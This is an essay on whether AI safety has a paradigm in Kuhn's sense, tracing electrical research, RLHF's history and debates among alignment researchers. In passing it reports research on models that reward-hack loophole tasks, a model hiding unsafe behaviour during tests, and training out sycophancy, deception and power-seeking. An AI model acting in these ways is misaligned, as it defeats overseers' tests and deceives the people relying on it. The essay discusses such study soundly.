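# Does AI safety have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and what does that mean for expert disagreement about risk?

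## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm and how a field acquires one

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a shared paradigm. People who work on AI safety dispute whether their field has one. A further question is whether the answer explains why experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI differ so widely, and how much weight those estimates deserve.

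Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm around 1958, during a year at a research centre full of social scientists. He noticed how often they disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists seldom had such arguments, yet Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers to the underlying questions. He concluded that they had achievements that everyone in their field recognised and that supplied model problems and solutions. He called these achievements paradigms.

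Kuhn introduced the concept of a paradigm to explain why some researchers do not argue about fundamentals. The concept concerns what a community treats as settled, which can later turn out to be wrong. Eighteenth-century physicists, for example, worked within Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and their successors replaced it with a wave theory.

Kuhn divided the life of a science into stages. In the pre-paradigm period, several schools with different assumptions, methods and favourite problems dispute the field's foundations. One school then produces an achievement impressive enough to win over most of the next generation. This begins normal science, in which researchers do detailed work that takes the achievement as its model and does not question it. Normal science eventually turns up anomalies, which are results that the paradigm gave nobody reason to expect. Further work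 resolves most of them, but if an important one resists for long enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. The crisis may end in a revolution, in which an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one. Normal science then resumes on the new model.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example of a field's early stages is electrical research in the eighteenth century. In its first decades there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. They mostly read each other's books, and they all drew on the mechanical philosophy of the day, which explained nature by the shape, size and motion of tiny particles. But their theories bore only a family resemblance to one another.

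One school, following older practice, took attraction and the production of electricity by friction to be the basic phenomena. Its members treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off systematic study of conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered, for as long as they could. Other electricians thought repulsion was as basic as attraction, but they could explain only the simplest conduction effects. A third group started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, while others pictured an effluvium given off by non-conductors. This group had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

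Without a common theory, early observers of electricity could not tell which facts mattered. Almost none of their descriptive accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. They left out the bounce because it looked mechanical, but later electricians would have wanted this kind of detail.

The change came from the fluid school. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently tried. They held a glass vial of water in one hand and touched the water to a conductor hanging from an electrostatic generator. When they took the vial away and touched the water with their free hand, they got a severe shock. The Leyden jar developed from these experiments, which had worked because the investigators happened to be holding the glass while standing on the ground. Researchers later learned that the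 jar needs a conducting coat outside as well as inside, and that the fluid is not really stored in the jar. Benjamin Franklin did many of the experiments that showed this, and had to revise the fluid theory drastically in the process. Kuhn regards his success in explaining the jar as the most effective argument for the revised theory.

Franklin's theory was still faulty, because it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thinks this is normal for a new paradigm, which has to look better than its competitors but never accounts for every fact. He requires a founding achievement to be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of doing science, and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. A result that left no problems to solve would not start a research tradition. The very few theories that seemed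 to solve all their problems, such as geometrical optics, soon became tools for engineers.

Franklin's theory met both requirements. It won so many adherents that, by Franklin's account, the abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see only one pupil still follow him. It also left open problems to work on. Electricians no longer had to worry about every electrical effect and could choose the ones the theory made interesting and build special equipment to study them.

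Coulomb's measurement of the force between charges shows how a paradigm helped electrical researchers design experiments. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and found no consistent regularity. Coulomb already supposed that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he knew which force to isolate and could design an apparatus to do it. Several of his contemporaries had predicted his result, and it surprised no one. Kuhn considered this typical of normal science, in which researchers often know roughly what they will find and need skill mainly to work out how to find it.

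Kuhn places the transition between 1740 and 1780, and he concedes that attributing it to one man is a simplification. He also notes that electricians discovered few new kinds of electrical phenomena in the half-century after 1740. The transition therefore didn't come from accumulating facts, which is some reason to doubt that a young field will settle down once it has more data.

### Puzzles, anomalies and revolutions

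Kuhn calls the problems of normal science puzzles and compares them to jigsaws. Researchers assume that a puzzle has a solution, so they blame a failure to solve it on the researcher rather than the theory. Rules also determine what counts as a solution. A child can make a pretty picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table, but solving the jigsaw requires using every piece, plain side down, until no holes remain. A problem's importance does not make it a puzzle, and Kuhn notes that finding a cure for cancer may not be one.

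Researchers can treat a failure as a puzzle for decades. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. People occasionally proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation, but nobody took the proposals very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the law had been wrong, and that the law itself did not need to change.

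A later failure in the history of electricity had the opposite outcome. James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory united electricity, magnetism and light, believed that all three came from displacements in a mechanical ether that obeyed Newton's laws. Physicists had already built equipment to detect motion through the ether and had detected none. They explained this by supposing that a moving body drags some of the ether along with it. But Maxwell had left drag out of his account of bodies in motion, and his successors found it very hard to add. As physicists came to accept his theory in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, a series of old observations became anomalous. After 1890 they tried repeatedly to detect motion through the ether and to fit drag into the equations, and ended up with many competing theories. Einstein published the special theory of relativity against this background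 in 1905.

Not every crisis ends in a new paradigm. Kuhn says researchers sometimes solve the problem within the existing paradigm, and sometimes label it and leave it for a later generation with better tools.

It can be hard to tell whether a present-day field is in crisis or has yet to acquire a paradigm, because the two periods look much alike. In both, researchers argue about methods and standards, versions of the theory multiply, and people turn to philosophy. Kuhn distinguishes them by the area of disagreement, which is smaller and more clearly defined in a crisis. The field's history also helps, since a field can only lose confidence in a paradigm it once had.

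### The disciplinary matrix and the correction of 1969

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely in the first edition (Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two senses), and in a postscript dated 1969 he distinguished the two that mattered. The broad sense, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, covers everything the members of a scientific community share that explains why they communicate so easily and make such similar judgments. The narrow sense refers to one part of that matrix, the exemplar.

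Kuhn described four ingredients and said that there were others. Symbolic generalisations are formal statements, or statements easily put into formal terms, that members use without dispute, such as *f* = *ma* in mechanics or Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*. Models range from convictions about what exists (heat is the energy of motion of the parts of bodies) to working analogies (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls), and they affect what members will accept as an explanation. Values are the standards by which members judge work, such as that predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative, and that theories should be simple and consistent. Two scientists who share these values may still apply them differently. Exemplars are concrete solved problems, like those that students meet in laboratories and at the ends of textbook chapters and those that researchers later meet in journals.

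Kuhn thought exemplars were the most novel and least understood part of his book. Students regularly report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly, but cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn thought these students did not yet know the theory, whereas the usual view is that they know it and need practice applying it. The law *f* = *ma* is a sketch of a law, which takes a different form in each situation. For a falling body it becomes *mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²), for a simple pendulum it becomes *mg* sin θ = −*ml*(d²θ/d*t*²), and for a gyroscope it takes a form whose resemblance to *f* = *ma* is hard to see. Students learn to see a new situation as like an old one by working through examples, and they can use the symbols only once they see that likeness.

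Researchers extend a science in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see this motion as like that of a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then worked out the swing of a real, extended pendulum by imagining it as many such point-pendulums whose bonds he could release at any moment. Daniel Bernoulli found the long-sought speed of water flowing from a tank by imagining the water's particles as moving separately, each rising as high as its speed would carry it. All three used the same law, and they handed on a way of recognising where it applied.

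A community can share exemplars without agreeing on how to interpret them. Kuhn notes that scientists may agree that Newton or Maxwell permanently solved a group of problems, yet disagree about what makes the solution permanent. Whether a field has solved cases that people imitate is therefore a better test for a paradigm than whether it has an agreed statement of principles.

The postscript also contains a correction that many people who call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic" overlook. In the main text, a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm. By 1969, Kuhn thought that every scientific community has something of the kind he had called a paradigm, and that this is true even of the rival schools in a field that has not yet matured. What changes at maturity is "not the presence of a paradigm but rather its nature". The mature kind points to challenging puzzles, offers clues to solving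 them, and assures a clever enough researcher of success. The 1962 preface had already come close to this view, saying that the early schools each have "something much like a paradigm" to guide them and that merely having one is not quite enough for the transition to maturity.

After Kuhn's 1969 correction, the question that matters is whether what researchers share lets them set one another problems and recognise the solutions. A group of AI researchers may have favourite examples, a common vocabulary and firm convictions and still be one school among several. Researchers in a field without a common paradigm may also work quite methodically within the paradigm of their own school.

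Groups with different paradigms have difficulty communicating. Kuhn calls this difficulty incommensurability, the lack of a neutral common measure for comparing paradigms. He gives three reasons for it. First, the groups disagree about which problems a theory must solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries, for example, rejected his dynamics because it didn't explain the cause of gravitational attraction. Second, they use the same words in different senses. People who took "space" to mean something flat by nature found curved space absurd. Third, they see different things when they look at the same scene. One group sees a swinging weight as a constrained body falling slowly, while the other sees a pendulum. Kuhn writes that debates between such groups tend to be circular, because each paradigm more or less meets the criteria its own supporters draw from it and fails some of those its opponents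 apply.

Most discussions of incommensurability concern revolutions, but Kuhn also applied the idea to the early schools. He thought they differed because they saw the world and practised science in it differently, not because of any failure of method. He also thought some argument was still possible across such a gap. In the postscript, he compared the two sides to speakers of different languages who need to translate.

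### Five tests for a mature paradigm

Kuhn gave no checklist for deciding whether a field has the kind of paradigm a mature science has. The five tests here are reconstructed from his book, and another reader might define them somewhat differently.

1. Researchers share exemplars. They learn from the same solved problems and model new work on them. One has to ask this of the whole field, since any school may have exemplars of its own. In a mature community, Kuhn says, a historian can find them with relative ease in the textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises.

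2. They agree on puzzles and on standards of solution. They can name the open problems, expect them to be solvable with the means at hand, and can tell when somebody has solved one. A man who built an instrument to measure wavelengths of light had to show from optical theory that his numbers really were wavelengths. If he could not, his colleagues might well conclude that he had measured nothing.

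3. They take fundamentals for granted in papers and in training. Electricians of the early eighteenth century wrote books for the educated public and built the subject up from first principles. Later ones wrote articles for each other and began where the textbook stopped, and before 1800 the layman needed a translation.

4. Rival schools have gone or become marginal. A few holdouts do not matter, and neither does a dispute on which no practical work depends. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids and not one. Electricians stayed divided about it for years, but they soon decided that no experiment could settle the matter, and both camps went on using Franklin's results. Chemists of the early nineteenth century likewise quarrelled over whether atoms existed while relying on the same laws of chemical proportion.

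5. They treat anomalies as problems within the framework. Faced with a result that does not fit, they look first for a mistake in the application, as the astronomers did with the moon, and leave the foundations alone.

The first two tests should count for more than the third and fifth, because a field can't pass them without having solved something. A close-knit group could pass the third and fifth just by declining to discuss its premises. We should also expect the tests to give conflicting results in a field that is changing, since Kuhn says that transitions to maturity have seldom been sudden or unequivocal.

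The list omits journals, learned societies and university courses because they are weak evidence that a field has matured. Kuhn found that in the natural sciences they had usually appeared along with a first paradigm. But he made an exception for fields such as medicine and law, which exist to meet an outside need, and he thought that in recent times these marks of a specialty had acquired a prestige of their own.

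### Which community the tests apply to

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from AI systems. A large part of it is alignment, the attempt to make these systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment researchers work on prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from roughly current machine learning methods. Others work on agent foundations, a theory of goal-directed agents meant to hold regardless of how they are built. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers disagree about what the field includes, for example whether it covers preventing deliberate misuse or unfair automated decisions, and whether AI safety has a paradigm can depend on how the field is defined.

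In his postscript, Kuhn says that a paradigm primarily governs a group of practitioners, not a subject matter. He admits that he had written as though subjects such as electricity and heat must each have their own community, when for long periods no single community had specialized in heat. An investigator should therefore first identify a group, by looking at who trained together, who attends the same conferences and who cites whom, and then ask what its members share. Such groups exist at every level, from all natural scientists down to specialties of perhaps a hundred people.

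In AI, there are at least three groups to distinguish. The largest is AI research as a whole, the people who build and study AI systems of any kind. AI safety is a smaller community that overlaps with it. The third group is the subfields within AI safety, such as mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations.

Whether a field has a paradigm does not settle whether its subfields, or the larger field it belongs to, have one. All physical scientists learn the laws of quantum mechanics, but they learn different applications, so that in Kuhn's words it "is not the same paradigm for them all". He describes an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Similarly, AI research might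 be a normal science while AI safety is not, and the members of one subfield might all build on the same solved problems while the wider field still argues about what the problem is.

A field can also mature without a contest between schools. Kuhn left biochemistry out of his general pattern because it formed when specialties that were already mature divided and recombined. If some part of AI safety grew out of machine learning in this way, it may have inherited exemplars from machine learning, and the story of Franklin and the electricians would then be the wrong comparison.

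## The view that AI safety has no paradigm yet

Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no paradigm yet. The view spread on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where they publish and debate much of their work. The pseudonymous shminux, in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* (April 2023), described it as "generally accepted" in local alignment circles. The introductory text *ai risk intro 2 solving the problem* opens by calling alignment pre-paradigmatic because the field has yet to reach a consensus about the true nature of its subject and how to approach it.

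In 1969 Kuhn corrected his account to allow that even a field's early schools have paradigms, so the claim that AI safety has none conflicts with his account if taken literally. The better claim to test is that AI safety as a whole lacks a mature paradigm.

### Placing a new result

People who hold this view sometimes compare alignment with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve different kinds of problem. A complexity theorist can open a paper by a stranger and immediately see where it belongs in the field. Most results are of a few types, such as an algorithm, a lower bound (a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of time or memory) or a proof that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Training in the field teaches people how valuable each type is and how it contributes to the shared project of defining classes of problems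 and telling them apart. An alignment researcher who opens a new forum post often has no better clues to where it belongs than a few keywords and the author's name, which links the post to a school of thought.

People can accept this contrast and still not want a single paradigm for alignment. One alternative is to sort research by how it contributes to the task "make AIs well-behaved". Some work clarifies what "AIs" or "well-behaved" means, some explores what those definitions imply, and some tries to solve the problem once it is defined. Several paradigms could then coexist. Supporters think it is too early to commit everyone to one definition. They also doubt that the field can rely on a theory of an abstraction such as agency, because paradigms of that kind have taken decades or centuries to develop, and powerful AI may arrive sooner.

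A stronger claim, from the philosophy of science, is that researchers must reach normal science before they can solve alignment. Its defenders counted three main research directions in 2022: agent foundations, prosaic alignment and assistance games, in which an AI system tries to learn what people want from how they behave. Researchers had no paradigm for choosing between them, so every direction looked worth pursuing, and prominent researchers said openly that they were confused about their subject. With a paradigm, they would know which facts to measure, which methods to use and what would count as a solution. The claim's defenders compare alignment with alchemy, whose practitioners agreed on what they wanted to make but were deeply confused about how.

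This claim is too strong. The investigators who made the Leyden jar had a mistaken theory and no common paradigm, so a field can produce a working device before it matures. Normal science also wouldn't guarantee a solution, since alignment may not be the kind of problem Kuhn called a puzzle.

### Agreed phenomena without agreed concepts

Dovetail, a research group that works on agent foundations, holds a more limited version of the view. According to its wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic*, researchers generally agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems in AI safety but lack an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. In many of its own research problems, Dovetail is therefore looking for definitions.

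Dovetail is betting that whether a system is safe depends largely on general properties of its design, such as how strong an optimiser it is or how closely it resembles an ideal agent. It hopes to describe these properties mathematically and to turn parts of the case that AI threatens human survival into theorems. But Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that the problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria". A proposed definition succeeds if people come to agree that it captures the relevant property. In *About this wiki*, Altair says he wrote a set of linked pages because the state of the field makes it hard to present the group's ideas in a clear order.

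Agreement on the phenomena doesn't count against the view. Early electricians all knew about attraction, and they still disagreed about what was basic.

A more serious difficulty is that agent foundations may be unusual. A researcher in the area explains in *Agent foundations* that its methods are almost entirely mathematical, although agents are part of the real world, and that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use. In *empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth were planning to study how chaos theory acquired a paradigm, and were unsure what having one would mean for a field that is more like mathematics than science. Agent foundations might therefore lack success criteria for reasons that don't apply to people who run experiments on language models.

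### The argument in four steps

The case for the view comes down to this:

1. Researchers share no formulation of the problem.
2. They have no agreed measure of progress.
3. They therefore have no puzzles in Kuhn's sense.
4. They therefore have no normal science.

The argument is valid only if "researchers" means the same group throughout. A single school might have its own formulation and measure, and could then do something much like normal science by itself. The argument therefore shows at most that the field as a whole has no paradigm.

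There is good evidence that researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that researchers may endorse the broad definition of AI safety as harm prevention but use a narrower one in practice. Work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy clearly fits the broad definition, yet people in the field tend not to count it as safety. This disagreement is about the field's borders, however, and a field with unclear borders can still have a well-defined central problem.

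*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by the pseudonymous researcher TsviBT (2025), gives better evidence about the centre. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) In November 2025, after about a decade working on alignment, TsviBT still called it "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody was close to knowing how to look for a solution. TsviBT told newcomers that they could not read up on the field's problems because no list existed, and that researchers had barely addressed basic questions such as what values are. TsviBT also warned that this advice was not the consensus, so it is mainly evidence of what one school thinks. Still, someone who wants to know what a value is before designing anything is hardly working on the same problem as someone who trains models to obey written rules. The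 first premise therefore holds if a formulation has to be precise enough to work from, but not if a common topic is enough.

The lack of an agreed measure of progress is harder to establish, because some people claim to see progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. It cites several measures, including how well models follow the written specification for their behaviour, but adds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. For capabilities, the post can refer to a well-known graph from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, but its own graphs are fake and sketch the author's intuitions. Some readers objected to the scale, saying the alignment curves would look worse on a linear axis.

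Another post from early 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, compares projects by the person-years they took. Its author suspects that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe was and probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. A few months earlier, TsviBT thought that nobody knew how to begin. People who shared a measure of progress could still disagree about how much work remains, but these two disagree about whether most of the work so far counts.

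Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why researchers cannot simply borrow a measure from machine learning. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do by scoring its average performance on public benchmarks, whereas alignment researchers have to show what a system can't be made to do and put a limit on the worst outcome. They learn little from a score of 99.9 percent, because the remaining 0.1 percent might include a catastrophe, and no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might meet. Checking by outsiders also seems rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, none cited an independent test of its central claim.

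Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for evidence in the field. Such a code could make claims easier to check, but it would not give alignment researchers a solved problem to imitate. In Kuhn's account, early researchers on electricity got their standards from a solved problem, Franklin's success with the Leyden jar.

### One result, two verdicts

One case illustrates the lack of common standards. Researchers trained models on tasks with loopholes and found that models that learn to cheat on these tasks also become misaligned in other ways, unless the training presents the cheating as acceptable. A reader of TsviBT's post cited this finding as an example of the best current alignment research.

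The finding is a success by the standards of prosaic alignment because it demonstrates a problem in a working model, other laboratories can try to reproduce it, and it comes with a remedy. TsviBT replied that it barely made sense to call such work alignment research, though some of it seemed good and helped other people see the risks. TsviBT judged the work by whether it brings anyone closer to understanding how to align an AGI, and compared the field to people trying to reach the moon starting with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most current research is like making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time.

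The two sides in this exchange disagreed about which problem the experiment was supposed to solve, though neither disputed the experiment itself. This kind of disagreement is one source of what Kuhn called incommensurability.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the same disagreement affects who stays in the field. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. After a few months she realises that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. He soon has some small results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely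 to decide whether humanity survives. He argues that the field nonetheless fills up with people like Bob, because their results are easier to measure than the importance of those results.

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would become paradigmatic and then advance much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". Critics answered that much of what he complained about was a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on, and that he was objecting to other researchers' taste. Kuhn's account partly supports the critics, because researchers in a mature science also choose problems they expect to solve. Wentworth's post also fits poorly with the view that AI safety has no paradigm, because he thinks one has formed to some degree and complains that it formed around the wrong problems.

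### Whether experiments can settle it

Some forum writers doubt that experiments will settle alignment into a paradigm, as they do in an ordinary science. There, they argue, rival frameworks predict different results, and experiments gradually eliminate those that predict badly. Nobody has to examine a framework's assumptions if its predictions keep coming true. But the rival approaches to alignment differ mainly about systems that do not exist yet, and people may get only one chance to align the first of them. Researchers would therefore have to examine the assumptions directly, by stating them more clearly, inviting criticism, and holding conferences about them. The aim would be to agree on whether an approach would help if it succeeded, though researchers could still disagree about which approach is most promising.

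This argument describes ordinary science as more settled than Kuhn thought it was. Astronomers kept Newton's law even when their calculations did not match the observed motion of the moon's perigee, and researchers studying electricity kept working without agreeing on how many electric fluids there were. But the practical work on electricity did not depend on the number of fluids. In alignment, no one has tested whether methods that work on today's systems will work on much more capable ones, and the answer affects which research is worth doing at all.

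Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from today's systems about future ones. If AI improves gradually, each generation will resemble the next, and it would be surprising if lessons suddenly stopped carrying over just before AI reached human level. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can develop "incrementally with our models". On this view, nobody needs to get everything right on the first try. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that alignment is extremely difficult, still fears there is not enough time.

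Gradual progress helps only if failures show up when researchers look for them. Navaie points out that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing could itself be a sign of deception. If the systems that matter could realistically do this, a long series of passed tests will reassure Leike's side more than Yudkowsky's, and more data won't necessarily bring the two sides closer to agreement.

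### Agreeing on progress

One participant in a LessWrong dialogue about paradigms and intellectual progress raised a different objection. He said that most people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic don't seem to have read Kuhn or to share a precise idea of what the word means. He had once thought the field should aim to become paradigmatic, but now thought it mattered more how well researchers could agree on what counts as progress and be right about it. A field that was good at this could form a paradigm, notice when that paradigm was failing, and form another.

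People can use a term correctly without having read the book it comes from, so the objection doesn't show that the description is false. But the objection casts doubt on what people infer from the description. "Pre-paradigmatic" suggests that a paradigm is coming, which Kuhn didn't guarantee. Some critics also accuse alignment theorists of using the word to excuse ideas that make no testable predictions.

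Agreement about progress is close to what Kuhn's puzzles require, so the proposal changes the goal less than it seems to. Its advantage is that researchers can work on it now. The participant suggested detailed reviews of important posts, a journal with selective editors, and public arguments that continue through several rounds of reply. The other participant worried that formal ratings would reward popularity, because people would follow the scores instead of judging the research themselves. A reader proposed checking this by looking at how highly researchers originally rated the old results they now regard as progress.

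Others on LessWrong think the field puts too much effort into explaining its frameworks. They read Kuhn as saying that a paradigm wins when it solves problems that people outside the school already consider important. An alignment researcher who took this seriously would ask members of rival schools which problems they most want solved, then try to solve one by his or her own methods.

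## The view that one paradigm already dominates

Some critics of alignment research think it already has a paradigm, but the wrong one. They usually mean prosaic alignment, in which researchers take a language model built with current methods, find a fault in its behaviour, and change its training to correct that fault. If this approach does dominate, people like TsviBT, who think nobody knows how to begin, are in roughly the same position as the abbé Nollet after other electricians had adopted Franklin's theory.

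### From theory to working models

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives a history of this approach, some of which he took part in at DeepMind and later at OpenAI. He writes that alignment research began a "partial paradigm shift" towards more practical and experimental work around the time OpenAI was founded in 2015. He contrasts this with work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers asked what they still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. In a 2018 post, Yudkowsky warned readers not to look for direct links between MIRI's research and its possible applications.

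In Ngo's account, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an early step. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei published little about his views at the time, so Ngo follows the change mainly through the writings of Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on agent foundations. Christiano came to expect AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky predicted. He also thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, a system he called "prosaic AGI". If he was right, researchers didn't have to wait for a theory of intelligence, because the systems they most needed to align would resemble the ones they could already experiment on.

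Ngo disagrees with much of what followed, but he thinks both predictions have come true. Successful predictions can win converts, but neither of these solved an alignment problem, and researchers can't model new work on a correct forecast. So neither prediction can serve as an exemplar for prosaic alignment.

The best candidate for a dominant paradigm is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training then rewards the model for outputs like the ones they preferred. Researchers justified RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Around 2018 they had three main proposals for scalable oversight. Christiano wanted to combine many systems that each imitate a person into a more capable one, Geoffrey Irving proposed debate between AI systems, and Jan Leike wanted AI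 systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.

Ngo says the engineering soon became disconnected from these ideas. Researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models, and eventually produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. DeepMind used RLHF on a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic used it on a forerunner of Claude and later replaced some of the human feedback with feedback from AI models. Researchers carried the method from one case to the next, much as Kuhn says scientists do with exemplars.

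However, RLHF is an odd exemplar for a separate field of alignment because it also helped turn language models into products. Ngo traces ChatGPT to InstructGPT and to WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that could browse the internet. People who wanted more useful chatbots could learn as much from RLHF as people who wanted safer ones, so it may belong to machine learning as a whole.

Ngo calls the shift partial because he thinks Christiano never worked out a defensible research strategy. Christiano had treated prosaic alignment and attempts to understand intelligence as alternatives. This ruled out an option Ngo now favours, developing a theory of agents and using it to align systems produced by ordinary machine learning. Ngo says the paradigm decayed over time into "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument from good consequences as a reason to build AI systems or join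 AI companies.

This is a loose use of "paradigm". In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm narrows the problems and solutions that a community will accept, so researchers' habit of excusing each other's projects could not be one. If alignment researchers came to accept nearly anything, they had less of a paradigm than before. RLHF and the experiments that grew out of it could be a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

### The accusations and the replies

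In his history, Ngo also accuses alignment researchers of doing a great deal to speed up AI and often deceiving themselves about their motives, and he says their colleagues were too afraid of powerful people to object. WebGPT is one of his examples. John Schulman, who worked on it, persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join him by arguing that a model that can look things up might be more honest. Their work led to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. A reader could accept these accusations without accepting that the field has a paradigm, or the reverse.

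Christiano has defended his work on RLHF by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result, in which OpenAI's labellers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a larger GPT-3 model trained on examples. But as Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo, that result probably overstates the advantage of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please labellers.

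Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that Christiano was right to try RLHF before more elaborate methods. He said a researcher who went straight to debate couldn't tell whether it worked because of the arguments or just because people had labelled the results. Marks also argued that the situation could be worse, because current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read, and they help with some tasks that nobody can score automatically. He wanted Ngo to weigh these benefits against the acceleration. Ngo answered that this would require judging what would otherwise have happened, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably, and that most of the good outcomes were luck.

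Marks's reply is also evidence about the paradigm. He wrote that as he read Christiano's choices, he kept thinking he would have made the same ones. One would expect people who share a disciplinary matrix to make such similar judgments. One person at one company is a small sample, but Marks holds a senior position in the kind of research Ngo describes.

In another exchange in the comments, one reader said that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper. Another corrected this, saying he had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text for recognising that the method would break down under too much pressure and measuring how much it could take. Ngo called this surprising and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. Yudkowsky admired the experiment without changing his position, whereas a founding achievement might have won him over.

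Ngo thinks the alignment community has become as rigid as the machine learning establishment was in the 2010s. He describes people who concede each of his points and then go back to what they were doing. He tells them to find an alternative or sit on a beach. Kuhn would have expected this appeal to fail, because he thought scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it. Their persistence is therefore some evidence that a paradigm exists, although people also ignore criticism to keep their salaries.

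### Ten failures and a score

An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows how routine some prosaic alignment work has become. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth), deception, power-seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

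For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which gives uneven progress a lower score. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but makes no progress on another gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

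Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the score with the other agents. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. For all ten failures, the model trained with the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always showed up in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

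Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety for comparison with the agents. They gave each person up to eight hours and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Unlike the people, however, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, which makes it look better than it is. The researchers therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

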